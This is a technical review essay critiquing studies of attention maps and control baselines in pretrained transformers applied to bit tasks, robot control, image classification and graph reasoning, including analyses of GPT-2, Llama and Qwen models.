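To find out what text pretraining contributed to maps like those of Ballout and colleagues, researchers need a control model that starts from random weights and goes through the same new training. A pattern that appears in both models comes from something they share, such as the architecture, the input format or the new training, so it is not evidence of what the model learned from text pretraining.

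A pattern that appears only in the pretrained model is harder to interpret, because text pretraining not only teaches language but also changes the typical size of the weights and may make the network easier to train further. Researchers can check for the size effect by drawing random weights with the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones. To check whether text in particular matters, they can pretrain on images or artificial sequences instead.

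### Readable maps on two bit tasks

Lu and colleagues ran several of these controls on their frozen GPT-2, training only the input and output layers, the position vectors and the normalisation steps on each new task. In bit XOR, the model reads two five-bit strings, one bit per token, and must predict whether the two bits at each position differ. In bit memory, it reads five 1,000-bit strings in pieces of 50 bits, then a copy of one string with about half of its bits hidden, and must restore the original. The other tasks were ListOps, handwritten digits (MNIST), two versions of a set of small photographs (CIFAR-10), and predicting which of 1,195 folds a protein has from its amino acid sequence.

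"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" plots the attention weights of the first layer and reports readable patterns only on the two bit tasks. On bit XOR, the attention map has a diagonal line because each bit of the second string attends to the bit at the same position in the first. On bit memory, the incomplete copy of a string attends to the matching string wherever it appears in the input, so this pattern depends on content as well as position.

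The frozen body with random weights also solved XOR perfectly. Its attention map had the same diagonal, but fainter, with more attention spread over the tokens in between. The diagonal therefore doesn't require text pretraining, although pretraining may have sharpened it.

The formula for the scores shows how a diagonal can appear when nobody trains the attention matrices. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the normalised vector at position *i*, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the scales of the normalisation step, the score is (leaving out shifts and biases)

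$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\,D\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,D\,u_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Training adjusts *D* and the vectors *u*, leaving only *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* frozen. With ten positions and hundreds of adjustable coordinates, training can make the score high whenever *j* is five places before *i*, even when *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are random. In an ablation on the pretrained model, training the output layer alone gave 56% on XOR, little better than chance. Also training the normalisation parameters raised this to 98%.

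The random model's diagonal may be fainter because its weights are small. GPT-2's default random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the 768 entries of each normalised vector have variance 1, the entries of queries and keys have variance 768 × 0.02<sup>2</sup>, or 0.31, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31. A token whose score is one standard deviation above average then gets only 1.36 times the attention weight of an average token, so attention starts out nearly even. If the model's weights were three times as large, the scores would be nine times as large and the factor would be about 16. Training can compensate for small weights by raising the scales in *D*, but it has to raise them more than it would with larger weights.

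The accuracy on bit memory fits this explanation. The table gives the test accuracy for five versions of the frozen body.

| Weights of the frozen body | Bit memory | XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on text (GPT-2) | 100% | 100% | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Random, default size | 75.8% | 100% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| Random, with GPT-2's mean and spread per layer | 100% | 100% | 37.4% | 97.2% | 56.5% | 11.0% |
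| Pretrained on bit memory | 100% | 100% | 35.4% | 97.8% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| Pretrained on images | 100% | 100% | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 7.5% |

A model can get 75% of the bits right by copying the visible half of the string and guessing the rest, so the random model's 75.8% suggests that it hardly looked up the stored strings. Random weights with the right mean and spread solved the task completely, so looking up a string by its content does not require anything specific that GPT-2 learned from text. Lu and colleagues published no attention map for the model with these weights. If its map on bit memory is as readable as GPT-2's, that pattern does not depend on text pretraining either.

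Pretraining affected how fast the models learned. On XOR, the text-pretrained model needed about a fortieth of the training steps that the random model needed. The model pretrained on bit memory needed six times as many steps as the text-pretrained one, so artificial data gave only part of the speed-up. Pretraining can thus have a real effect even when final accuracy is equal, and a single map drawn after training would not show it.

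### ListOps accuracy and depth

On ListOps, the text-pretrained model was 4.1 points more accurate than the random model. Giving the random model weights of the same size as the pretrained model's closed 3.1 points of that gap. If the test set had 2,000 expressions, as in Ballout and colleagues' experiments, the remaining point is within sampling error.

It is also doubtful that any of these models evaluated the inner lists. As with Ballout and colleagues' BERT, a model could score about 38% by guessing from the outer operator alone, if the outer lists hold ten digits. The pretrained model scored close to that, and Lu and colleagues quote 38% for a transformer trained entirely on the task. If the model never evaluates the inner lists, the absence of a readable ListOps map is unsurprising.

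The published attention maps cover only the first layer, which is a poor place to look for the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained model needed at least two layers to outperform the random one. Lu and colleagues kept only the lowest layers of the frozen model and trained just the normalisation parameters and the output layer. With one layer, the pretrained and random models both scored 17%. With two layers, the pretrained model reached 36% and the random one stayed at 16%. With six, they reached 38% and 35%.

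The difference was sharpest when Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer and left the input layer random. With 12 layers, the pretrained model scored 33% and the random model 17%. Training only the output layer cannot change the attention weights, so an attention map from this setup would show what the pretrained matrices do without further training, but Lu and colleagues did not publish one. The 33% is uncertain, because another ablation in the same paper gives 15% for training only the output layer of the pretrained model. They note that results depend heavily on how an untrained input layer is initialised, which might explain the discrepancy.

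Not all text-pretrained models show this advantage. Frozen BERT scored 38.3% on ListOps, about the same as GPT-2, but T5 and Longformer scored 15.4% and 17.0%. Findings from GPT-2 alone may therefore not apply to text-pretrained models in general.

Results on CIFAR-10 photographs are better evidence that pretrained weights contain something useful beyond their size. GPT-2 beat the default random body by 6.5 points, and the size-matched random body did worse than the default one. In models with 24 and 36 layers, the lead was still about 6 points. Lu and colleagues found no readable attention pattern on this task, so the attention maps do not explain the pretrained weights' clearest advantage. The readable patterns are on tasks that suitable random weights also solve.

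### Robot control with and without pretraining

In robot control, training usually updates all the weights, so the two models can move away from their starting points. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on recorded runs of the simulated robots Hopper (one leg), Walker2D (two legs) and HalfCheetah. Each time step enters the model as three tokens: the reward still to be collected in the run (the return-to-go), the state of the robot's body, and the action it took. For Hopper, the state is a list of 11 numbers and the action is a list of 3. The model learns to predict the next action. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

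Averaged over nine datasets, GPT-2 scored 80.1 and a transformer trained from scratch scored 74.7. GPT-2 is also far larger than that transformer, so pretraining is not the only difference between them. Reid and colleagues pretrained a model of the smaller size on Wikipedia, and it scored 78.3. Image GPT, which has GPT-2's type of architecture but learned to predict pixels, scored 3.7.

Reid and colleagues also compared attention maps on Hopper. In the early layers, both GPT-2 and a randomly initialised network attended to every third preceding token, so states attended to states and actions to actions. The input format is a likely cause. All states pass through the same input layer, which gives their vectors a common component, so an attention head will tend to treat them alike whatever its weights. The stripes in the attention maps reflect the repeating three-token structure of the data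 rather than anything learned from text pretraining.

In the last layer, the random network spread its attention fairly evenly, while GPT-2 attended heavily to the initial return-to-go. Reid and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 makes stronger use of the goal. However, the initial return-to-go is also the first token, where text-pretrained models often have an attention sink. Putting the state first in each time step would distinguish the two explanations, because a sink would move to the first state, while attention that reflects use of the goal would stay on the return-to-go.

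### How far the hidden states moved

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, used the same data to compare the insides of GPT-2, image GPT and a randomly initialised model of GPT-2's size. One question was how much fine-tuning changes the hidden states. Individual coordinates are a poor guide, because a network can rotate or rescale all its vectors without any change in how they relate to one another. Takagi therefore used linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the relations:

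$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

*X* and *Y* contain the hidden states of the same examples before and after fine-tuning, one example per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. The norm ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. If *X* and *Y* have one column each, CKA equals their squared correlation. For example, if three examples have the values −1, 0, 1 before fine-tuning and −2, 1, 1 after, the products sum to 3 and the squares sum to 2 and 6, so CKA is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75.

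In both pretrained models, CKA between the hidden states before and after fine-tuning was low in almost all layers. It was generally higher in the random model, particularly in the lower half of the network. Yet the pretrained models' weights hardly changed. Takagi explains this by noting that the weights near the input changed most, and that every later hidden state includes the early layers' output.

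This result rules out the simple explanation that GPT-2 keeps its old hidden states and reuses them for robot tasks. It is weaker evidence about language because, before fine-tuning, the robot data reached GPT-2 through a new, untrained input layer. The "before" vectors were therefore GPT-2's responses to arbitrary input, not representations of text.

CKA also gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. Replacing the first with something unrelated lowers CKA to 0.0001, even though the second is unchanged, while replacing only the second leaves CKA at 0.9999. A low value can therefore mean that the whole representation changed or that only one dominant coordinate did.

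Takagi next asked how much the hidden states reveal about the robot data, using *mutual information*. For two discrete quantities, it is

$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t}p(x,t)\,\ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *X* is a fair coin toss and *T* always records it correctly, their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the record is right 75% of the time, it is 0.13 nats, and if the record is unrelated to the toss, it is 0.

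Hidden states are continuous vectors whose probabilities nobody can list, so Takagi trained a second neural network *f* to estimate the value:

$$\hat I(X;T)=\max_f\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[f]-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{f}\big]\Big)$$

The network gets pairs of a data point and a hidden state, and learns to give high values to pairs from the same example and low values to pairs from different examples. The estimate is higher when the two kinds of pairs are easier to tell apart.

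By this measure, the random model's hidden states carried more information about both the input and the correct action than GPT-2's did. Image GPT's carried almost none. Takagi concludes that GPT-2's performance does not come from a better fit to the robot data.

The estimates are shaky, as Takagi partly acknowledges. They use only 100 examples, while each hidden state has 768 entries. An estimating network with two layers of 400 units can memorise which 100 pairs belong together, and if the estimate comes from those same pairs, it will be high even when the paired items are independent. Multiplying all hidden states by ten leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but it can alter how much the estimating network learns in its 1,000 training steps. The ranking of the models may therefore partly reflect the scale of their hidden states. The comparison would be more convincing if it held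 for several sample sizes and on examples that the estimating network had not seen.

### Learning Hopper from a single time step

Takagi's most striking result came from restricting the models, which normally see the last 20 time steps, to the current one. GPT-2 then scored 83.7 on Hopper and the random model −0.2, but their scores on the other two robots were almost identical. These figures come from one training run per model, while the table shows averages over two.

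| Robot | GPT-2, 20 steps | Random, 20 steps | GPT-2, 1 step | Random, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 81.3 | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| Walker2D | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 35.6 |

With the second run included, GPT-2 and the randomly initialized model no longer tie on Walker2D. The spread of the random model's two scores implies that one run reached 69 and the other only about 2. GPT-2 learned the task both times. Its advantage is that it trains more reliably, since the random model can also reach a good score.

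Takagi proposes that GPT-2 acquired "context-like information" from text and uses it when the real context is missing. But the weights of a language model cannot contain the robot's previous positions. GPT-2's success also shows that the current time step is enough to control Hopper. The randomly initialized model failed to learn from the same information, which suggests that it was harder to train. Reid and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their untrained transformers tended to score lower as they grew larger, whereas pretrained ones improved.

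To look for the source of the advantage, Takagi then replaced one of the random model's 12 layers (called blocks) with the corresponding block of GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model on Hopper without context. Every replacement sped up learning except that of block 1, the second from the bottom. The differences were smaller on the other two robots, but block 1 again did not help.

Takagi takes this to mean that all the other blocks contain useful information related to context. But the blocks of a language model do different things with text, and it would be odd if nearly all of them contained the same knowledge about robot control. A general property of trained weights, such as their size, would explain more simply why almost any block helps. Lu and colleagues' size-matched weights would test this. If a block of random weights with the same mean and spread as a GPT-2 block's helps as much as the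 GPT-2 block itself, the benefit does not come from anything specific to text.

### Attention distance and heads that attend to the current token

Takagi's last piece of evidence for context-like information is *attention distance*, the average number of positions between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

A token's attention distance is the average number of places back it attends, weighted by attention. If a token gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to the previous token and 0.2 to the token five places back, its distance is 1.3. For the models trained without context, Takagi compared the distance in each block before fine-tuning and after four epochs, when GPT-2 already scored well and the random model did not. The distance changed a lot in the random model but barely changed in GPT-2, except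 in block 1 (and in block 2 on HalfCheetah). Takagi concludes that GPT-2 retains a way of using context that it learned from text.

The attention distances add little to what was already known. GPT-2's weights hardly changed during fine-tuning, so its attention was likely to stay similar whether or not it helped. Takagi measured the distances on inputs of 20 time steps, although these models had trained only on inputs of one, and the attention behaviour preserved over longer distances did not affect their scores. The attention pattern can also change while the distance stays the same. A token has a distance of 3 if it gives all its attention to the token three places back, or if it splits its attention equally between itself and the token six places back.

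Takagi ran the models with one attention head per block, but GPT-2 was pretrained with 12. If the pretrained matrices went into the one-head model unchanged, its score for two tokens would be the sum of the dot products from all 12 original heads, divided by √768 instead of √64. One softmax would then turn this sum into a single set of weights. The original model can have one head attend to the previous token while another attends to the start of the text, but the one-head model would merge their scores, so the attention distance GPT-2 preserved would not be the one it had when processing text.

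In *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for heads whose combined matrix *A* = *W<sub>Q</sub>W<sub>K</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> has diagonal entries that are positive and, on average, more than eight times as large as the other entries. If the entries of the input vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a token's expected score with itself is the sum of the diagonal of *A*, and its expected score with any other token is 0. Such a head attends mainly to the current token, even when the input layer is untrained.

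Three of the 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer met this condition, both before and after fine-tuning. This could help with a robot like Hopper, where the current state largely determines the right action, and hurt on tasks where the past matters. Consistent with this, GPT-2 scored 77.9 on Hopper, compared with 67.4 for a model trained from scratch. In a large maze, which the model has to learn from its earlier movements, GPT-2 took 257 steps to reach the goal, while the model trained from scratch took 195.

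GPT-2 has these heads, but text pretraining does not always produce them. Zhao and colleagues found none in CLIP's text encoder, which learned to match captions with images, or in GPT-J, which learned to predict the next word as GPT-2 did, but from a different collection of text. On the same Hopper data, CLIP's encoder scored 66.9 and GPT-J scored 71.6, both much closer to the model trained from scratch than to GPT-2. The heads cannot explain the result Takagi obtained without context, because with a single time step there is no earlier state to ignore.

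Image GPT is a limited control because it may have failed due to the difficulty of fine-tuning its weights on this data, regardless of what it learned from images. Takagi found that its gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, were very large and came mostly from the first normalisation step. The training procedure shrinks gradients above a fixed limit, which left little signal for the other weights. Removing the limit for ten epochs improved the model's action predictions but barely raised its scores. Lu and colleagues' frozen image-pretrained model did well on most of their tasks, so the two studies do not show that text pretraining is generally better than image pretraining.

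### A Llama block inside an image classifier

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, tested whether a small part of a language model can help with images. They inserted the last block of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model near the end of a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and treats each as a token. A trainable linear layer before the block converts the ViT's vectors to the length Llama uses, and another after it converts them back. They kept the Llama block frozen and trained everything else from scratch. They also let every patch attend to every other patch and removed Llama's position information, so the block worked quite differently from how it does on text.

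Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.1% to 80.7% for a small ViT and from 80.6% to 81.7% for a larger one. Pang and colleagues propose that such gains arise because the block acts as a filter that recognises informative patches and amplifies their contribution to the prediction.

Their evidence comes from comparing two kinds of map with the true outline of the object in each picture. The first map shows *activation size*. For each patch, they subtracted the image's average vector from the patch's vector and took the length of the result, or computed a related measure from the vector's Fourier transform. They rescaled each image's values to between 0 and 1. The second map shows how much attention the classification token gives to each patch, summed over the heads.

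They turned each map into a mask by selecting all patches above a threshold. The overlap score is the number of patches in both the mask and the object, divided by the number in at least one of them. If an object covers 40 patches and a mask selects 50, with 30 in both, the score is 30/60, or 0.5.

For both sizes of ViT, activation magnitude matched the objects better than attention did. It also generally matched them better in the models with a Llama block than in those without one. A few attention heads picked out the object, but most were noisy. Vector lengths therefore revealed information that attention weights did not, as in the norm-based maps of BERT.

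Parts of the procedure favour activation size over attention. For each image, Pang and colleagues chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that gave the best overlap with the true outline. If they rescaled attention the same way as activation, a single patch with extreme attention could distort the whole map. Suppose one background patch has a weight of 0.30, the object's patches have 0.02 each and the remaining patches have almost none. After rescaling, the object's patches are at about 0.07, so even the lowest threshold excludes them, although the weights clearly separate the object from the rest of the background. The main chart also shows the better of two activation measures, while attention had only one. A measure that depends only on the ranking of the patches would be fairer.

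It is also unclear how large activations on the object would help the classifier. As in a standard BERT classifier, the prediction depends on the classification token alone, so the final vectors of the patches have no effect on it. Pang and colleagues recognise this gap and bridge it with an assumption. The block, which can be written as a function *F*, processes a weighted sum of the incoming patch vectors *z<sub>v</sub>* to update the classification token. They assume that the result is proportional to the sum of the separately processed patches:

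$$F\Big(\sum_v w_v z_v\Big)\;\propto\;\sum_v w_v\,F(z_v)$$

The two sides are equal if *F* is linear, but a transformer block is not linear. For example, if *F*(*z*) = *z*<sup>2</sup> and two patches have values of 2 and −2 and equal weights of 0.5, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. Both patches would look bright in the activation map, yet together they would contribute nothing to the classification token. Pang and colleagues did not measure whether the real block is closer to linear than this example.

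The controls measured only accuracy, and they rule out some simpler explanations for the gain. A small ViT with the same number of additional trainable weights but no Llama block reached 80.4%, half the gain from the pretrained block. A small ViT with a randomly initialised Llama block reached 76.9%, well below the plain ViT. The pretrained block also beat both controls on point clouds, motion forecasting and questions about three-dimensional scenes.

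However, Pang and colleagues trained the random block together with the rest of the network and kept the pretrained one frozen. The difference between 80.7% and 76.9% therefore combines the effects of pretraining and freezing. The pretrained block reached only 78.9% when they trained it too, so freezing clearly matters. Pretraining adds 2.0 points when both blocks are trained, but its effect when both are frozen is unknown because they never tested a frozen random block. Lu and colleagues' results show that such a block can do surprisingly well.

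In shorter training runs, pretrained blocks from OPT, another family of language models, improved on the plain ViT's 75.3% accuracy only when they came from models with at least 1.3 billion parameters. Blocks from the two smallest models lowered accuracy to about 72%, although these runs also used a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

Pang and colleagues report how well the activation maps match the objects for the plain ViT and the ViT with a pretrained Llama block, but not for the ViTs with only extra linear layers or a random block. The extra linear layers alone might make the activations concentrate on objects, since they account for half of the gain in accuracy. Measuring the overlap in these controls, which were already trained, would show how much of the sharper focus depends on Llama's pretrained weights.

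## Attention maps in large language models given graphs and time series

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of them. Unlike text, it has no order, so researchers have to choose one before a language model can read it. The resulting attention map mixes the effects of the graph with those of the chosen order. Studies of larger language models, such as Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether these maps reflect the graph. Time series already have an order, but attention maps from forecasting models are no easier to interpret.

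### A five-node graph written as text

Suppose a graph has nodes 0 to 4, with edges between 0 and 1, 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 3 and 4. As a list of edges it becomes

`(0,1) (0,3) (1,2) (1,4) (3,4)`

This is 25 tokens if each bracket, digit and comma counts as one. The graph contains the cycle 0–1–4–3–0. To detect it, a model has to combine edges that share a node, such as `(1,4)` and `(3,4)`.

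In a head that follows edges, the tokens for a node should attend to the tokens for its neighbours. Node 4 has the neighbours 1 and 3, so the last 4 in the list should attend more to the 1s and 3s than to the 0s and the 2. But the nearest 3 is two tokens back and the nearest 0 is 17 back, so a head that attends mostly to recent tokens would also attend more to that 3 than to that 0.

The pair `(1,2)` gives a fairer test because the 2, which is not a neighbour, is ten tokens back, while the neighbouring 1 is twelve back. A head that attends by recency would therefore give more weight to the 2, even though the 1 is the node connected by an edge. If a head gives neighbours more weight in comparisons like this across many graphs, with the nodes renumbered and the edges reordered at random, its attention map follows the edges. The two studies that seem to disagree both used other definitions.

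### Position effects in a fine-tuned Llama

In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to classify nodes in four graphs. The nodes of WikiCS and PubMed are articles that link to or cite one another. Amazon-Ratings connects products that customers often buy together, and Roman-Empire connects words that depend on each other grammatically. The researchers turned the text of each node into a single vector, so each node takes up one token. The prompt lists the central node, which the model has to classify, along with eight of its neighbours and eight neighbours of each of those, for a total of 73 nodes.

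They expected the central node to receive the most attention, its neighbours less, and the neighbours' neighbours least. To keep the layout constant, they padded the lists to a fixed length and shuffled the nodes. Attention between node tokens then depended mostly on position. Along the list, it formed a U shape or a long tail and rose sharply at the last nodes, while the central node received far less. Attention from the words of the prompt to the nodes was closer to what they expected, peaking at the central node's direct neighbours.

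The expected pattern may not be a good standard for judging attention between nodes. Llama attends only to earlier text and produces its answer after the prompt, so the words at the end of the prompt have to collect the information. Attention from those words to the nodes is a more direct route to the answer than attention between nodes, and it roughly matched the graph.

Guan and colleagues also scrambled the connections. The results were mixed, although they concluded that scrambling had almost no effect on accuracy. Swapping the sets of second-order nodes between first-order ones lowered accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.5% on WikiCS and from 83.7% to 83.6% on PubMed. This may be because an article's topic is clear from its own text and its direct neighbours, whichever neighbour the more distant articles belong to. On Roman-Empire, however, shuffling the positions of first- and second-order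 nodes lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 62.9%, so the model does use some of the structure there.

Attention to the central node hardly changed when the researchers substituted unrelated nodes at random. In a smaller prompt with eight neighbours, the first neighbour on the Roman-Empire dataset gave the central node a mean weight of 0.023, and the eighth gave it 0.004. All eight means were unchanged to three decimal places after the substitution, although the same kind of substitution lowered accuracy in the larger prompt by 23 points. These averages therefore mainly reflect position. The model may still respond to the substituted nodes, because their value vectors differ even when the weights are the same.

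In another experiment, each node token could attend only to earlier tokens of direct neighbours, which forced the attention map to follow the graph's edges. Accuracy rose from 80.7% with ordinary attention to 83.1% on Roman-Empire and from 77.5% to 78.2% on WikiCS, but fell from 82.9% to 80.5% on PubMed. A mismatch between the attention map and the graph evidently does little harm to accuracy on these tasks.

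### A sawtooth in the middle layers

In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined general-purpose Llama 3 and Qwen3 models without fine-tuning them. They wrote each graph as a list of edges grouped by source node, the first node in each edge. Certain heads in the middle layers then showed a sawtooth pattern, a row of triangles along the diagonal of the attention map. The authors conclude that the models spontaneously reconstruct the graph's structure, but that the attention sink dilutes the signal.

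A match is defined against a target in which two tokens are connected if both belong to edges with the same source node. In the example, the target consists of three triangles, which cover tokens 1 to 10 (source 0), 11 to 20 (source 1) and 21 to 25 (source 3).

The target does not match the graph. It includes attention from the 3 in `(0,3)` to the 1 in `(0,1)`, although nodes 1 and 3 are not neighbours. It excludes attention from the 4 in `(3,4)` to the 4 in `(1,4)`, although that link closes the cycle. The sawtooth is therefore evidence that some heads attend within a group of text that shares a source node, but not that they follow edges.

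A preference for recent tokens could produce much of the same pattern. Liu and colleagues score a head by keeping its largest weights, as many as the target has entries, and smoothing the result. The score is

$$C=(1-E_{\text{in}})(1-E_{\text{out}})$$

where *E*<sub>in</sub> is the share of the target that the kept weights miss, and *E*<sub>out</sub> is the share of the area outside the target that they fill.

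In the five-node example, there are 325 pairs in which a token attends to itself or an earlier token, and the target contains 125 of them. Without the smoothing, keeping 125 pairs at random would score about 0.24. If a head's weights depended only on token distance, the score would keep the 125 closest pairs. About 100 of these fall inside the triangles and 25 outside, which gives 0.80 × 0.875, or 0.70. A head that uses no information about the graph would therefore look well aligned with it. The paper reports no position-only baseline.

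Liu and colleagues recognise a related problem in that a simpler measure rewarded heads attending mostly along the diagonal. Keeping a fixed number of weights lowers these heads' scores because it also includes their weak weights away from the diagonal. A head that attended in a broad band around the diagonal would still score well.

Repeated digits are another possible cause. Grouping puts the two 0s of `(0,1) (0,3)` close together, so a head that attends to earlier copies of the same token would add to the first triangle. An ungrouped list, such as `(0,1) (1,2) (3,4) (0,3) (1,4)`, would help separate these explanations. If the 3 in `(0,3)` attends more to the distant 1 in `(0,1)` than to the nearer 4 in `(3,4)`, neither recency nor repetition explains the difference.

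### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that affects an attention map.

| | Guan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One vector per node, listed by neighbourhood | Text, listed edge by edge |
| Training on graphs | Fine-tuned | None for the main models |
| Part of the map | Average over all heads and layers for the full node map | Selected heads in middle layers |
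| What counts as a match | More attention to central nodes | Attention within edges that share a source node |

Averaging across heads could by itself hide a sawtooth pattern. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. If 20 of them give a neighbour a weight of 0.30 and the others give it 0.01, the average is 0.016, which would be hard to notice on a heatmap.

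An author can also make the reverse error by showing only the few maps, out of 1,024, that happen to resemble the target. Liu and colleagues guard against this by selecting heads with a fixed procedure, but that procedure favors heads that reflect the layout of the text as well as those that reflect any structure in the data.

The findings are compatible because a model could have a few heads whose attention stays within groups of edges while its average attention depends mainly on position. Neither study shows a head that attends more to graph neighbours than to equally distant non-neighbours.

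### Moving attention away from the sink

Liu and colleagues also intervened on the models. Their method, SLASH, takes a share of the attention on the first token and distributes it over the other tokens. With *α<sub>i0</sub>* as the weight on the first token and *γ* as a number between 0 and 1, the new weights are

$$\alpha'_{i0}=\gamma\,\alpha_{i0},\qquad \alpha'_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\left(1+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha_{i0}}{1-\alpha_{i0}}\right)\ \text{ for } j>0$$

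Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the sink, 0.10 to tokens in the same group and 0.10 to everything else. With *γ* = 0.5, the sink's weight falls to 0.40 and the other two rise to 0.30 each. SLASH triples both the structural attention within the group and the attention to the remaining tokens, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, an attention sink with weight *λ* multiplies the distance between any two positions' attention outputs by 1 − *λ*. A sink with weight 0.80 therefore leaves 20% of the distance. All distances shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The shrinking can still matter because the layer adds the head's output to its input vector, and a smaller output changes that vector less.

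The simplification leaves out 10% to 11% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 17% to 22% in Qwen3-8B. Removing this attention lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy with SLASH on cycle detection from 90.5% to 83.8%, so at least some of it is useful for that task.

Accuracy rose in all five general-purpose models. The average over nine graph tasks went from 28.2% to 35.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.4% to 36.7% in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy hardly changed in models already fine-tuned on graph problems. The researchers chose *γ* for each model and task on a separate set of about 100 examples.

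The gains do not correspond closely to the sawtooth heads. The table shows accuracy when SLASH changed different parts of two models. A graph is bipartite if its nodes can be split into two groups with edges only between the groups. A Hamilton path visits every node exactly once.

| Heads changed | Llama: cycle | Llama: bipartite | Llama: Hamilton | Qwen: cycle | Qwen: bipartite | Qwen: Hamilton |
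|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Sawtooth heads only | 67.0% | 32.5% | 31.8% | 14.3% | 9.8% | 17.5% |
| All heads in their layers | 68.0% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 90.5% | 57.0% | 31.8% |
| All heads in all layers | 67.5% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 81.0% | 63.8% | 31.8% |

Changing only the sawtooth heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on cycles by more than half, although it should have helped if those heads carried the graph and the sink held them back. Changing every head in the same layers produced the large gain, and changing every head in the model also helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing single heads disrupts how they work together within a layer. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that Qwen3-8B does better on these prompts whenever it attends less to the sink. The choice of layers clearly matters in Llama, where changing all of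 them almost eliminated correct answers about bipartite graphs.

Some of the improvement from SLASH may come from models giving valid answers more often. One set of molecule tasks required a "Yes" or "No" answer. On a task about HIV, three unmodified models scored exactly 93.2%, probably by always answering "No", and a fourth scored 6.8%, the score that always answering "Yes" would then give. Unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.3%, lower than it would have scored by always giving either answer, so most of its replies were probably invalid. SLASH raised its score to 67.0%. On a task about the blood-brain barrier, SLASH raised the same model's score from 6.0% to 43.0%, exactly what three other models scored without SLASH, which again suggests a constant answer.

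No general-purpose model gained more than 1.2 points from SLASH on shortest-path problems, which require a model to follow edges. On a sentiment task where Liu and colleagues consider the graph irrelevant, SLASH still raised Qwen3-8B's score from 51.3% to 61.3%, though it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.8% to 58.3%. The experiments show that the amount of attention on the sink affects the answers, but not that the models answer better because SLASH uncovers a graph in the sawtooth.

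SLASH also worked on ungrouped edge lists, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles from 31.5% to 84.3%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the selected heads do more than detect grouped text. But SLASH strengthens all attention outside the sink, so it could help even if those heads show no pattern on ungrouped text.

### Attention to distant neighbours and wrong answers

Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) compared attention on correctly and incorrectly answered questions in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*. They took small neighbourhoods from three citation graphs and described each node by its label and its neighbours. One node's label was missing, and the model had to name the most common label among that node's neighbours. Since the prompt states the neighbours' labels, the model has to find and count them but does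 not have to judge what a text is about.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which generates its answer from the last token of the prompt. They ranked each neighbour's label by counting how many other tokens had a higher attention score from that last token, so a rank of 0 means the label came first. They used one late layer and the quarter of heads with the highest scores before position information is added.

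Neighbours further away in the prompt had worse ranks. At similar distances, ranks were worse for wrong answers than for right ones, and ranks for wrong answers also worsened faster with distance. Loveland and colleagues fitted the trends over ranges of distance that contained both right and wrong answers, to avoid comparing only easy cases with only hard ones.

This is stronger evidence than a single heatmap because it covers many prompts that weren't chosen for how their heatmaps looked, and it links attention to success at a comparable distance. An attention pattern that looked the same in right and wrong answers would be unlikely to explain errors.

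However, the correlation doesn't establish a cause. A node with many neighbours makes the prompt longer and the counting harder, which could affect both attention and accuracy. The rank also depends on prompt length, because a label in the top tenth of the scores can rank no lower than about 50th among 500 tokens but as low as about 200th among 2,000. Longer prompts also tend to put neighbours further apart, so some of the slope may come from prompt length alone. Dividing each rank by the number of tokens would remove this effect.

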